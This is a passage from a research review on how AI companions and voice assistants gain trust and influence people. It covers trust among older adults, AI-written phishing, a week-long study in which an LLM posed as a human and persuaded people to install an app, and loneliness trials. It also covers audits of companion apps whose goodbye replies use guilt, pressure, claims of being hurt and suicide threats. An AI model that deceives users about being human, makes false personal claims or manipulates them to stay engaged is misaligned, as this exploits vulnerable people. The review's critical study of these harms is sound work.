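The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the title, because participants met both characters in one short session and the contrast was hard to miss. The results come from questionnaires, and nobody had to follow bad advice or pay for anything. The experiment had no younger comparison group, so it can't show that older people are more impressed by titles than younger people are.

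The effect of sociability is harder to interpret because the friendly assistant also said more, such as that tomatoes are very nutritious. Sociability seemed to help most with people who never used digital devices, but only three of them heard the sociable version. Zhong and Ma also cite an online shopping experiment in which a sociable assistant increased trust among older people who were confident online, while a task-focused one worked better for those who were not.

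### AI-written emails and imitation grandchildren

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing information. They recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and sent each of them between one and three emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

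With 108 people, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%. The researchers sent 268 emails in all, and about 4.5% of them succeeded. A criminal can send one person many more than three emails, and each attempt raises the chance that at least one will work.

Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", but some might have stopped when a website asked for a password or a payment. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. One who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

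The test shows that AI-written emails can fool some older volunteers. It had no younger participants and no emails written by people, so it can't show whether older people are easier to fool or whether AI makes phishing more effective. The emails also involved no voice and no long relationship, so we can't use the 11% figure to estimate how many people would trust a companion.

Scams that imitate a relative's voice call for other defences. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. The groups discussed scams that use deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Most participants had heard of these scams. Some could not believe they would fall for one, while others, especially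 those who had been through a scam, were afraid it would happen again.

Many participants relied on advice from younger relatives. One participant's grandson had advised ignoring unknown callers, because anyone with important news would leave a message. Ignoring such calls would have defeated the agents in the staged government scam, but participants said it also made them miss urgent medical calls. Others planned to phone the relative directly or had agreed on a family code word.

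One woman had already used a family question when a caller claimed to be her grandson. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. The method works only if the person becomes suspicious during the call, and better voice clones may make that less likely. Participants in the focus groups only said what they would do, so the results don't show how many would remember the code word if they heard a voice that sounded like a frightened grandchild.

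### What companions may offer isolated people

Too little trust can also harm older people by keeping them from technology that would help. *Factors influencing older adults' adoption of AI voice assistants* (Li and Wei, 2025) describes how people with poor eyesight or limited movement can use voice assistants to make calls, control appliances, set medication reminders and get help in an emergency. In its survey of 413 older people in Shanxi, China, those who considered the assistants more trustworthy were more willing to use them. The survey did not measure whether using the assistants improved people's lives.

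There is some evidence that talking to an assistant can ease loneliness. Zhong and Ma cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues in which lonelier older people were more likely to see a voice assistant as human, and their loneliness fell as they came to see it that way. Loneliness can also change for other reasons, so a trial with a comparison group would better show whether the assistant was responsible. Ideally, some participants would receive regular calls from a volunteer instead, to test whether the benefit came from the assistant in particular or from any regular contact.

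If that result is right, seeming human may help a companion comfort a lonely person and also make its sales pitch harder to refuse. This is not a reason to deny lonely people companions, since a product could offer conversation without letting the character sell anything. A trial could measure loneliness and unwanted purchases separately.

People with dementia need separate trials. A companion that can answer the same question all day might calm someone who is distressed and give a carer some rest. But a notice that the character is artificial does little for someone who forgets it, and the consequences can be serious. Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man, died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot. Trials should therefore measure distress, the burden on carers and whether participants understand what they are talking to, which researchers can't learn from healthy older volunteers.

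### Groups called vulnerable without a test

Researchers sometimes call a group vulnerable without comparing it with anyone else. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) surveyed 31 professionals, almost all from Nigeria. It gave each a vulnerability score based on how worried they were about scams, whether a scammer had recently targeted them, how confident they were in recognising AI content and how much effort they put into checking messages.

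In her analysis, being a recent target was the strongest predictor of the vulnerability score, but recent targeting was already part of that score, so the two were bound to be related. The time the migrants had spent abroad and the money they sent home had no significant effect on the score. The survey didn't test whether anyone could recognise AI content or would fall for a scam, and it included no people from other backgrounds, so it offers no evidence that these migrants are easier to deceive than other people.

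The evidence that older people are vulnerable to companion AI is stronger, but still indirect. Researchers have tested older people with a fake government agent, medical voice assistants and phishing emails. None of those tests had a companion AI build a relationship with someone and then ask for something against that person's interests. Lonely people haven't been tested this way either, and researchers have mostly inferred their risk from surveys about scams.

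Most minors have little money of their own, so financial loss is a poor measure of the harm a companion could do them. The more relevant risks are sexual conversations, dangerous advice, disclosing private information, and depending on a character at the expense of friendships. Adults' responses to investment games or scam calls can't establish how likely any of these harms are for a 13-year-old.

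## Experiments lasting days or weeks

Most experiments on voices and personas finish within an hour, but in a few, people talked to chatbots for one to eight weeks. In the experiment closest to romance fraud, a chatbot posed as a human, built a friendship and then asked for a favour.

### A week of texting with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, also tested whether an LLM could do the trust-building work. They recruited volunteers mainly through the lead researcher's university and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other was an LLM, but the volunteers believed both were human. Twenty-two people finished, 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, most with university degrees.

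The LLM and the human partners both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks and real victims' chats. The plan relied on emotional support and steady contact. The conversations stayed platonic, but the partner's persona was always the opposite gender from the participant. The LLM played either a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi or a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai, and the human partners played similar characters.

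Participants would soon have identified an ordinary chatbot, because it replies instantly in long, polished paragraphs and never writes first. The researchers therefore built extra software around the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The software split long replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. If the conversation lapsed, a separate LLM judged whether the participant would welcome another message. The model received a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. It still forgot one participant's name and reintroduced itself by mistake, but participants readily accepted excuses about being forgetful.

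At the end of the week, participants gave the LLM higher overall trust scores than the human (p = 0.007). The LLM also scored higher on emotional trust and on how connected participants felt to it. It scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings too, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Participants may have felt this close to the LLM partly because it was more available than the human partners, who were university staff texting as part of their regular work. The LLM could keep a conversation going all day, and one participant called its company "almost addictive". Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Gressel and colleagues describe this as nearly twice as many as the human received, but those shares imply 2.3 to 4 times as many. A person who had replied as often might have earned as much trust.

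Some participants suspected they were talking to an AI. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Hindsight can make people feel that they knew all along, but it wouldn't help them pick the right partner, so they must have noticed real differences during the week and explained them away. Listeners in the Mandarin experiment similarly recognised a sales voice without becoming wary of it.

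### Ten installations against four

On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The request stood in for the moment when a scammer recommends a fake investment platform. The LLM succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%, or about 10 and 4 people out of 22. Gressel and colleagues call the compliance rate significantly higher for the LLM, but they give no p-value in the main text.

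Each participant received both requests, so the right test is a paired one, which compares each person's two decisions. It counts only people who installed exactly one app, because those who installed both or neither don't show which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each person counted would be equally likely to have installed either app. The chance that six out of six such people would install the LLM's app is then 1 in 64, or 1 in 32 (p = 0.03) if the test also allows for all six installing the human's.

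Totals of 10 and 4 fit five different patterns, and the p-value depends on which one occurred:

| Installed both apps | Installed only the LLM's | Installed only the human's | Installed neither | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the LLM. That is plausible, since some people will try any app a friend suggests, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish it.

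The two partners also promoted different apps, each with its own pretext. The LLM recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so participants may have found one app more useful. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half the participants.

The human partners had only six hours of training over two days. Real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their staff were probably less effective. The trial therefore suggests that an LLM can match or beat lightly trained beginners, but it is weaker evidence that one would beat an experienced criminal.

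Ten of the 32 people who started the main study left before the end, citing a lack of time or interest. People who found their partners dull were probably more likely to leave, so the remaining 22 may have been easier to charm than most people. But they were well educated and probably more used to digital technology than many fraud victims. Installing a free app risks far less than sending money to a stranger, and Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as a forecast of financial losses.

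The experiment can't show whether a week of friendship made anyone more compliant, because neither partner asked a comparison group to install the app on the first day. It also can't show whether voice or gender mattered, because the researchers banned calls and voice notes and no participant had a partner of the same gender.

### A month of text or voice

A much larger trial did compare voice with text. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) presents an accompanying analysis of real ChatGPT use.

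The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text only, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive one. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss set personal topics, set non-personal topics, or anything they liked. People in the voice groups heard a male or female voice, also chosen at random. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, all measured by questionnaire.

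The final analysis covered 981 people with an average age of about 40, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. About 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and a similar share had never used a companion app. The results therefore show how mostly new users responded to a general assistant over a month. People may respond differently to a character they chose as a partner.

Many participants dropped out or broke the rules. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same trial, reports that 2,539 people enrolled, so the analysis covered only 39%. The largest group of exclusions, 644 people, had missed too many daily tasks. People who found the chatbot tiresome or upsetting would be more likely to stop, so the researchers would lose some of the reactions they wanted to measure. They also excluded 29 people who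 had been given a voice but typed instead, a rule that could remove people only from the voice groups.

### Two accounts of the same trial

The trial's results changed between versions. The March 2025 draft of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues, reported that at an average level of use, talking to a chatbot seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than typing did. The advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice.

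The team later revised the paper and retitled it *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The new abstract reports that the assigned conditions, including voice and an engaging style of speech, had no significant effects on any of the four outcomes, although the chatbot and its users behaved differently across conditions. Both versions report the same number of participants, so the change comes from the analysis rather than from new participants.

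The earlier result was fragile because it compared people at the same level of use. The researchers assigned the voice at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. If an expressive voice tempted sociable people to chat for half an hour, while only very lonely people typed for that long, the half-hour talkers would look less lonely than the half-hour typists even if the voice did nothing for them. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem and measures the voice's effect better.

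The lack of significant effects is good evidence that voice does not have a large effect on the average new user. But the trial could easily have missed an effect that is small or takes longer than a month to develop. With about 327 people in each of the text, neutral-voice and engaging-voice groups, a simple comparison of two groups would have a little over a 70% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial should no longer be cited as evidence that voice chatbots reduce loneliness.

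### A voice of the opposite gender

The March 2025 draft also reported the gender finding most relevant to companion apps. People who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who heard a voice of their own gender. The estimated differences between the two groups were 0.17 for loneliness and 0.16 for dependence.

In one respect, this is better evidence than most research on gendered voices. The researchers assigned the voice's gender at random, so whether it matched the participant's gender was random too. The same voices appear on both sides of the comparison, because a female voice is the opposite gender for men and the same gender for women. If one voice sounded unusually warm, the effect would largely cancel out.

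But the finding was exploratory. The researchers searched for patterns across many traits of the users and the chatbot, and about one comparison in 20 will pass the usual threshold for significance even when there is no real effect. The revised abstract does not mention the voice's gender among its findings, though this doesn't refute the link, since an abstract has room for only the main results. The link still needs a new study designed to test it.

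If the link is confirmed, it could still come mainly from men who heard a female voice or mainly from women who heard a male one, and each result would suggest a different warning. It might also depend on romantic attraction, which researchers can't infer from a participant's gender. The trial did not test compliance, because the researchers did not have the voice ask for money, a purchase or private information.

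### Heavy use and worse outcomes

Both versions of the paper report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the revised abstract, people who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it and to have more problematic use. The researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, so the extra use may have caused the worse outcomes, but other explanations are just as possible.

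Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. The researchers measured loneliness at the start, which helps account for this, but loneliness can change during a month. A man whose partner leaves him in the second week may become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT every night. His records would show heavy use and a worse outcome even if the conversations comforted him. Unemployment, illness or insomnia could also increase both chatbot use and loneliness. Similarly, trust in the chatbot may lead to dependence or result from it.

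Following people for longer can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier later. According to 404 Media, the researchers surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other. But the participants chose how much to use chatbots, and the time between surveys was long enough for a breakup or a new job to affect both use and loneliness.

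Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies companion apps, notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that neither the four-week trial nor the 12-month study had a comparison group without AI. A change in everybody's loneliness over the month could therefore be due to the season, the daily surveys or taking part in a study. To test whether heavy use is harmful, researchers would need to assign the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

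### Comparisons with word games, journals and other people

Several shorter trials included a group without a chatbot. In one, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to text with a companion chatbot or play text-based word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed four surveys and gave interviews on the first and last days. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

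Word games are a sensible comparison because they also take ten minutes at a screen each day, but without a character who seems to care. However, total use was only three and a half hours over three weeks, and a devoted companion user might talk for that long in a weekend. With about 90 people in each group, the trial was also more likely than not to miss a modest effect.

People varied around the average, and those with a stronger wish to connect socially tended to see the chatbot as more human. De Freitas cites a longitudinal study in which people who saw a companion as more human also reported that it had more influence on their dealings with other people. A wish for company may make a persona more influential, but nobody randomly assigned that wish, and "more influence" could mean that people practised conversation or that they withdrew from friends.

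UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the AI friend did no better than the journal.

De Freitas points out that the students in the human group had briefly met in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends, which may matter a lot in the first term. The result is a reason not to treat an AI friend as a replacement for company, though an app with a good memory might do better.

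De Freitas and his colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not build up. This is consistent with the student trial if a companion makes people feel better for an hour or so without changing how lonely they are in general. A company could profit from this, because users who get only brief relief have a reason to return the next day.

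A larger experiment suggests that the longer-term effect may be negative. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a four-week study by CESifo, an economics research network based in Munich, of more than 12,000 French adults. Chatbot conversations could make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier. A study of that size can detect effects that the 183-person word-game trial would miss, so the lack of an effect in that trial is not very reassuring.

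These trials measured well-being, which is only indirectly related to manipulation. A lonely user may be more reluctant to lose a companion and therefore more willing to pay to keep it. None of the trials had the chatbot take advantage of that.

### Learning to confide in an AI

A month with a chatbot can also change whom people want to confide in. At the start and end of the MIT and OpenAI trial, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose both a chatbot and a human, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

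| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, start | Chose AI, end | Chose a human, start | Chose a human, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The preference for AI grew when people talked to it about their own lives or about whatever they liked, but not when they discussed impersonal subjects. Five minutes a day was enough to produce this change, though most people still wanted to talk to a human as well. Familiarity with ChatGPT alone is a poor explanation, because the participants who discussed impersonal subjects used the same chatbot for the same number of days.

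However, the personal group started out 11 percentage points keener on AI than the non-personal group, although random assignment should have produced groups with similar preferences. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce starting differences this large only about once in 300 trials. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot probably dropped out of the group that had to do it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences when they compared the groups, but this can't account for the people who left, who might have ended the month less keen on AI.

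The researchers also used an LLM to label 13 kinds of behaviour in the conversations, such as a participant sharing a problem or the chatbot expressing affection. Twelve predicted a greater preference for AI and a weaker preference for humans at the end. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in how often the chatbot validated a person's feelings was associated with nearly double the odds of choosing AI. People who share more problems also receive more validation, so the validation may not have caused the change. Only the chatbot's requests for personal information predicted neither preference. If warmth matters more than questioning, a companion could win people's confidence without seeming to pry.

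Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments on whether it matters if people get the partner they prefer. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text chat and told them which it was. The final analysis covered 944 people.

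Participants rated the AI's empathy clearly above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. Those who wanted a human but got an AI rated its empathy about the same as other participants rated a human's. Yet an LLM rated the AI's replies as no more empathetic when the participant had chosen the AI, so the choice seems to have changed how people experienced the same kind of message. Choosing among voices or personas may not have the same effect.

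A five-minute conversation also affected whom people wanted to talk to next. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Talking to an AI also shifted preferences towards AI among people who had originally wanted a human. But the AI wrote about 57 words per message and the human listeners only 15, so, as in the seven-day trial, people may have been responding to how much attention they got. They were also never offered a friend as the alternative.

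Preferring to confide in AI is different from doing what it asks, and all these answers come from questionnaires. The preference may still matter for manipulation. Someone who tells a companion about debts, fears and family quarrels instead of telling a friend gives the company information it could use in a sales pitch, and misses a conversation with someone who might object to the purchase.

### Hidden influence and open requests

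A chatbot can talk with people for weeks and have little influence on their views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. The chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

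The covert chatbot hid its purpose, so it fits the usual idea of manipulation better than the open one, but it was far less effective. This may be partly because people heard less argument from it. A chatbot that argues only when a topic comes up may have few chances to do so, whereas an open conversation can stay on one issue throughout. The result is therefore poor evidence that honesty itself makes a chatbot persuasive, but it does count against the fear that an assistant could easily change people's politics through occasional slanted remarks.

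In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people at open persuasion. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is much closer than a changed opinion to what a scammer or a company wants. The human persuaders were far more experienced than the staff in the seven-day trial. The AI's persuasive skill could also serve a fake charity or an investment fraud, though giving to charity after hearing a persuasive case is not a sign of manipulation.

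These results conflict less with romance-baiting than they seem to. The gangs spend weeks building trust, rather than dropping hints, and then make an explicit request. The eight-week experiment tested gradual influence without a request, and the donation study tested how well an AI can ask for a donation. The seven-day trial included both friendship and a request, but no group received the request alone.

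Companion characters can act hurt when a user tries to leave, which De Freitas thinks appeals to people's urge to look after someone in distress. He therefore predicts that such appeals will work better on users who have grown attached through repeated conversations, personal touches or shared confidences. Researchers could test this by giving some people a month with a companion and others only a few minutes, then having the character make the same plea to everyone. Varying the character's voice and gender would show whether either makes the plea harder to refuse, and whether any advantage lasts beyond the first meeting.

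## Audits and usage data from companion apps and voice assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided what the chatbot would say. Audits record what commercial products say and sell without a researcher's script, and usage data show how people talk to those products outside a study.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell gives the app a clear signal that the user is leaving and a last chance to change the user's mind.

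To find out how apps use that chance, the researchers tested Flourish and five popular companion apps. An LLM played the user, although the abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells". It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times per app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so the companion had no earlier relationship to draw on.

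Two of the researchers then checked each reply for six manipulative tactics, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly. They found at least one tactic in 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five popular apps (37.4%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish had none in 200 replies, so its true rate is probably below 2%. The 37.4% gives each app equal weight regardless of its number of users, so it isn't the share of all goodbyes that get a manipulative reply.

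The audit can't show who was responsible for the clingy replies. Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users, so a possessive reply there may come from the character's creator. The underlying model may also have learned to write such replies from romantic fiction. The Flourish result shows that a companion can respond politely when people leave, but it doesn't show that the other companies instructed theirs to cling.

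Some of the tactics are milder than others. The most common, "premature exit", includes replies such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say. A character that describes grabbing the user by the arm is harder to excuse.

### Longer chats and costly requests

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built. Participants then had to send a goodbye and randomly received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

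| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims that leaving hurts the companion | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
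| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.

All five replies kept people in the chat for longer. The headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from the number of messages people sent after the hint. This amounts to about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone kept writing after a polite goodbye. The hint was also worded "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and people naturally respond by asking what it is. In some of the extra messages, people were therefore just finishing an exchange that the companion had left open.

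Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer. In a sample of conversations in which people had written back, 75.4% of the people said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, but others were not, including one who asked the companion that had grabbed them, "Are you threatening me?"

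Engagement is a poor measure of compliance. Someone who answers "You can't stop me" counts as engaged because they sent another message, but they have refused the request. Even those who stayed did so for only a minute or two. To test whether people would comply with a costly request, the researchers could have had Jessie ask them to buy a subscription before they left, and counted how many paid. The extra minute still has some value to companies that show advertisements, as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all did at the time of the audit.

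The hint kept people chatting longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't make them more likely to say they would quit. The neutral reply in that experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and hidden a small effect of the hint. Even so, a company that tracked both chat time and cancellations would have reason to drop the pleading and keep the hints.

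In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This is a weak test of De Freitas's later prediction that appeals for care work better on attached users, because ten more minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot creates little attachment and the hint appeals to curiosity instead of sympathy.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* gives some idea of what leaving is like after a longer relationship, drawing on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should keep it. Another tried to break up with a jealous Character.ai boyfriend, and the character threatened suicide. A user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the company may not have written this behaviour.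 The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships online, so the interviews can't show how often such things happen.

### How apps earn money from intimacy

The apps advertise closeness on their store pages. Rauh and colleagues quote HiWaifu's offer of a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend", and Linky's of "advanced AI voice and text features". The researchers paid for a subscription to each of the five apps they studied and recorded 276 dark patterns in all. Many concerned money, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X".

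The companies behind these apps often don't make clear what a voice call costs. Nomi has voice calls, for example, but neither Nomi nor Replika clearly explained what a subscription would unlock. The product doesn't always match the advertising either. One reviewer complained that Linky's voice sounded like any other robotic text-to-speech program.

Paradot told the test user that the character was forming memories of their conversations. When the user tapped to see them, the app first showed an offer to upgrade. It was in effect charging the user to see what they had already told it, and the offer would be more tempting to someone who had confided a lot.

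Replika, Linky and Paradot also give the relationship a level, as in a video game. Users raise it by doing certain things in the app, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Some users choose an app for its sexual content. A man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* was drawn to an app called Kindroid because it could make explicit images, which Replika and Nomi could not.

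The character can take part in the sale. In Replika, it stands in the background of the subscription screen and reacts happily when the user buys it something. A woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO described a more troubling case. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more messages. This would clearly be manipulation if the company had planned it. But hers is one account, and a model imitating a moody boyfriend could produce the same arguments without anyone planning to profit from them.

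Users who pay may still get something in return. Another participant, who is autistic, said his companion was worth the $40 he paid because it understood his problems with his family. The comfort was real, but it depended on the character's false claims that it was autistic too and that its own family had disliked this.

Message limits and advertisements give companies more reason to keep users attached, because they bring in more money when people talk more or spend longer in the app. If a lonely man makes friends and cancels his subscription, the company loses revenue even though he is better off. Competition and the fear of annoying users put some limit on how far companies go to keep people attached, as the ratings of the clingier goodbyes suggest.

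Attachment also gives the company power over people who already pay. In research that De Freitas reviews, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member. An earlier study described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it. When the company removed erotic role-play, many users wrote about the change as the loss of a loved one. The company can also charge users more to keep their companion, and they can't easily move the same character to a competitor.

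Forecasts of the companion AI market's size deserve little trust. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, cite a consultancy's estimate that the market will reach about $141 billion by 2030. Rauh and colleagues cite an article with a forecast of $120 million in companion app revenue for 2025. Unless the consultancy was counting a much broader market, its forecast would require revenue to grow more than a thousandfold in five years.

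### Flirtatious voices for sale

A company can buy a ready-made voice for a seductive character. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices for games, films and other products, has offered categories such as "seductive", "flirty" and "submissive". Ross and colleagues took the most popular male and female voice from each of three flirtatious categories. These voices had names such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue". For comparison, they added four ordinary voices, such as a news presenter.

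The researchers recruited 120 listeners in the United States and Canada and deliberately included many who were not heterosexual. Each person heard 30 clips and picked three adjectives for each from a list of 36. They had already sorted the adjectives into groups, such as dominant, submissive and sexual, and checked them against published ratings of the words.

When the flirtatious voices read the company's flirtatious scripts, 57% of the adjectives people chose for the women's voices were sexual, compared with 46% for the men's. When the same voices read a neutral passage, the figures fell to 36% and 18%. Choosing at random would give 14%, since five of the 36 adjectives were sexual. The men's voices therefore sounded sexual mainly because of the words, while the women's voices still sounded sexual when reading the neutral passage. This may be partly because the company's sample descriptions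 for all three women's voices asked for "breathy" speech.

This comparison involves only three voices of each gender, and three others might have given a different result. The analysis allowed for differences between listeners but not for the small number of voices. Men attracted only to women were the most likely to choose sexual adjectives for the flirtatious women's voices and the least likely to choose negative ones, so the same design affects listeners differently.

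The study is good evidence about what one large supplier sold and how it sounded to people, but not about companion apps or compliance. It also shows a weakness in text-only audits, since a transcript would not include the sighs.

### Signs of attachment in ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI's analysis of its own users has the same limitation, because it was based on transcripts. Phang and colleagues had an LLM label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations so that nobody had to read them. The LLM had a set of 25 questions, starting with five broad ones, such as whether the conversation suggested loneliness or dependence. If the answer was yes, it answered narrower ones, such as whether the user had expressed affection or the chatbot had used a pet name.

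These labels describe language and can't measure attachment directly. The researchers checked them against only a small set of examples. But among roughly 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that the labels flagged, so the labels do pick up something relevant to attachment.

In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of the signs were between three and ten times as common in voice as in text. These users had chosen how to talk, so the difference doesn't show that talking aloud makes people attached. Someone who wants company may be more likely to use voice than someone fixing a spreadsheet. In a 28-day trial run alongside the analysis, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear sign that voice users spoke more emotionally. They concluded that people looking for emotional conversation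 tend to choose voice.

The usage data is useful for learning who uses voice mode, but it is poor evidence of how voice affects them. If people who want comfort tend to choose voice mode, a manipulative voice product would reach many of them even if the voice itself didn't increase their attachment.

The researchers also followed people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the newest voice mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. For any one sign, only the top tenth, about 600 people, showed it regularly, and a few people showed the signs in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most users' conversations stayed the same or became less emotional, but a small group's became more emotional.

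An average over all users would hide the people most likely to be at risk. If one user in a hundred became dependent, a company could truthfully report that the typical user was fine. Signs of dependence are probably more common in companion apps than in general assistants.

### Detecting dependence and deference

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for similar signs in companion apps. They analysed 114 chat histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.ai and Replika, after removing pure role-play chats. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that may point to excessive reliance and, separately, 35 harms. The separate lists let them record that someone relied on a companion without assuming that it harmed them.

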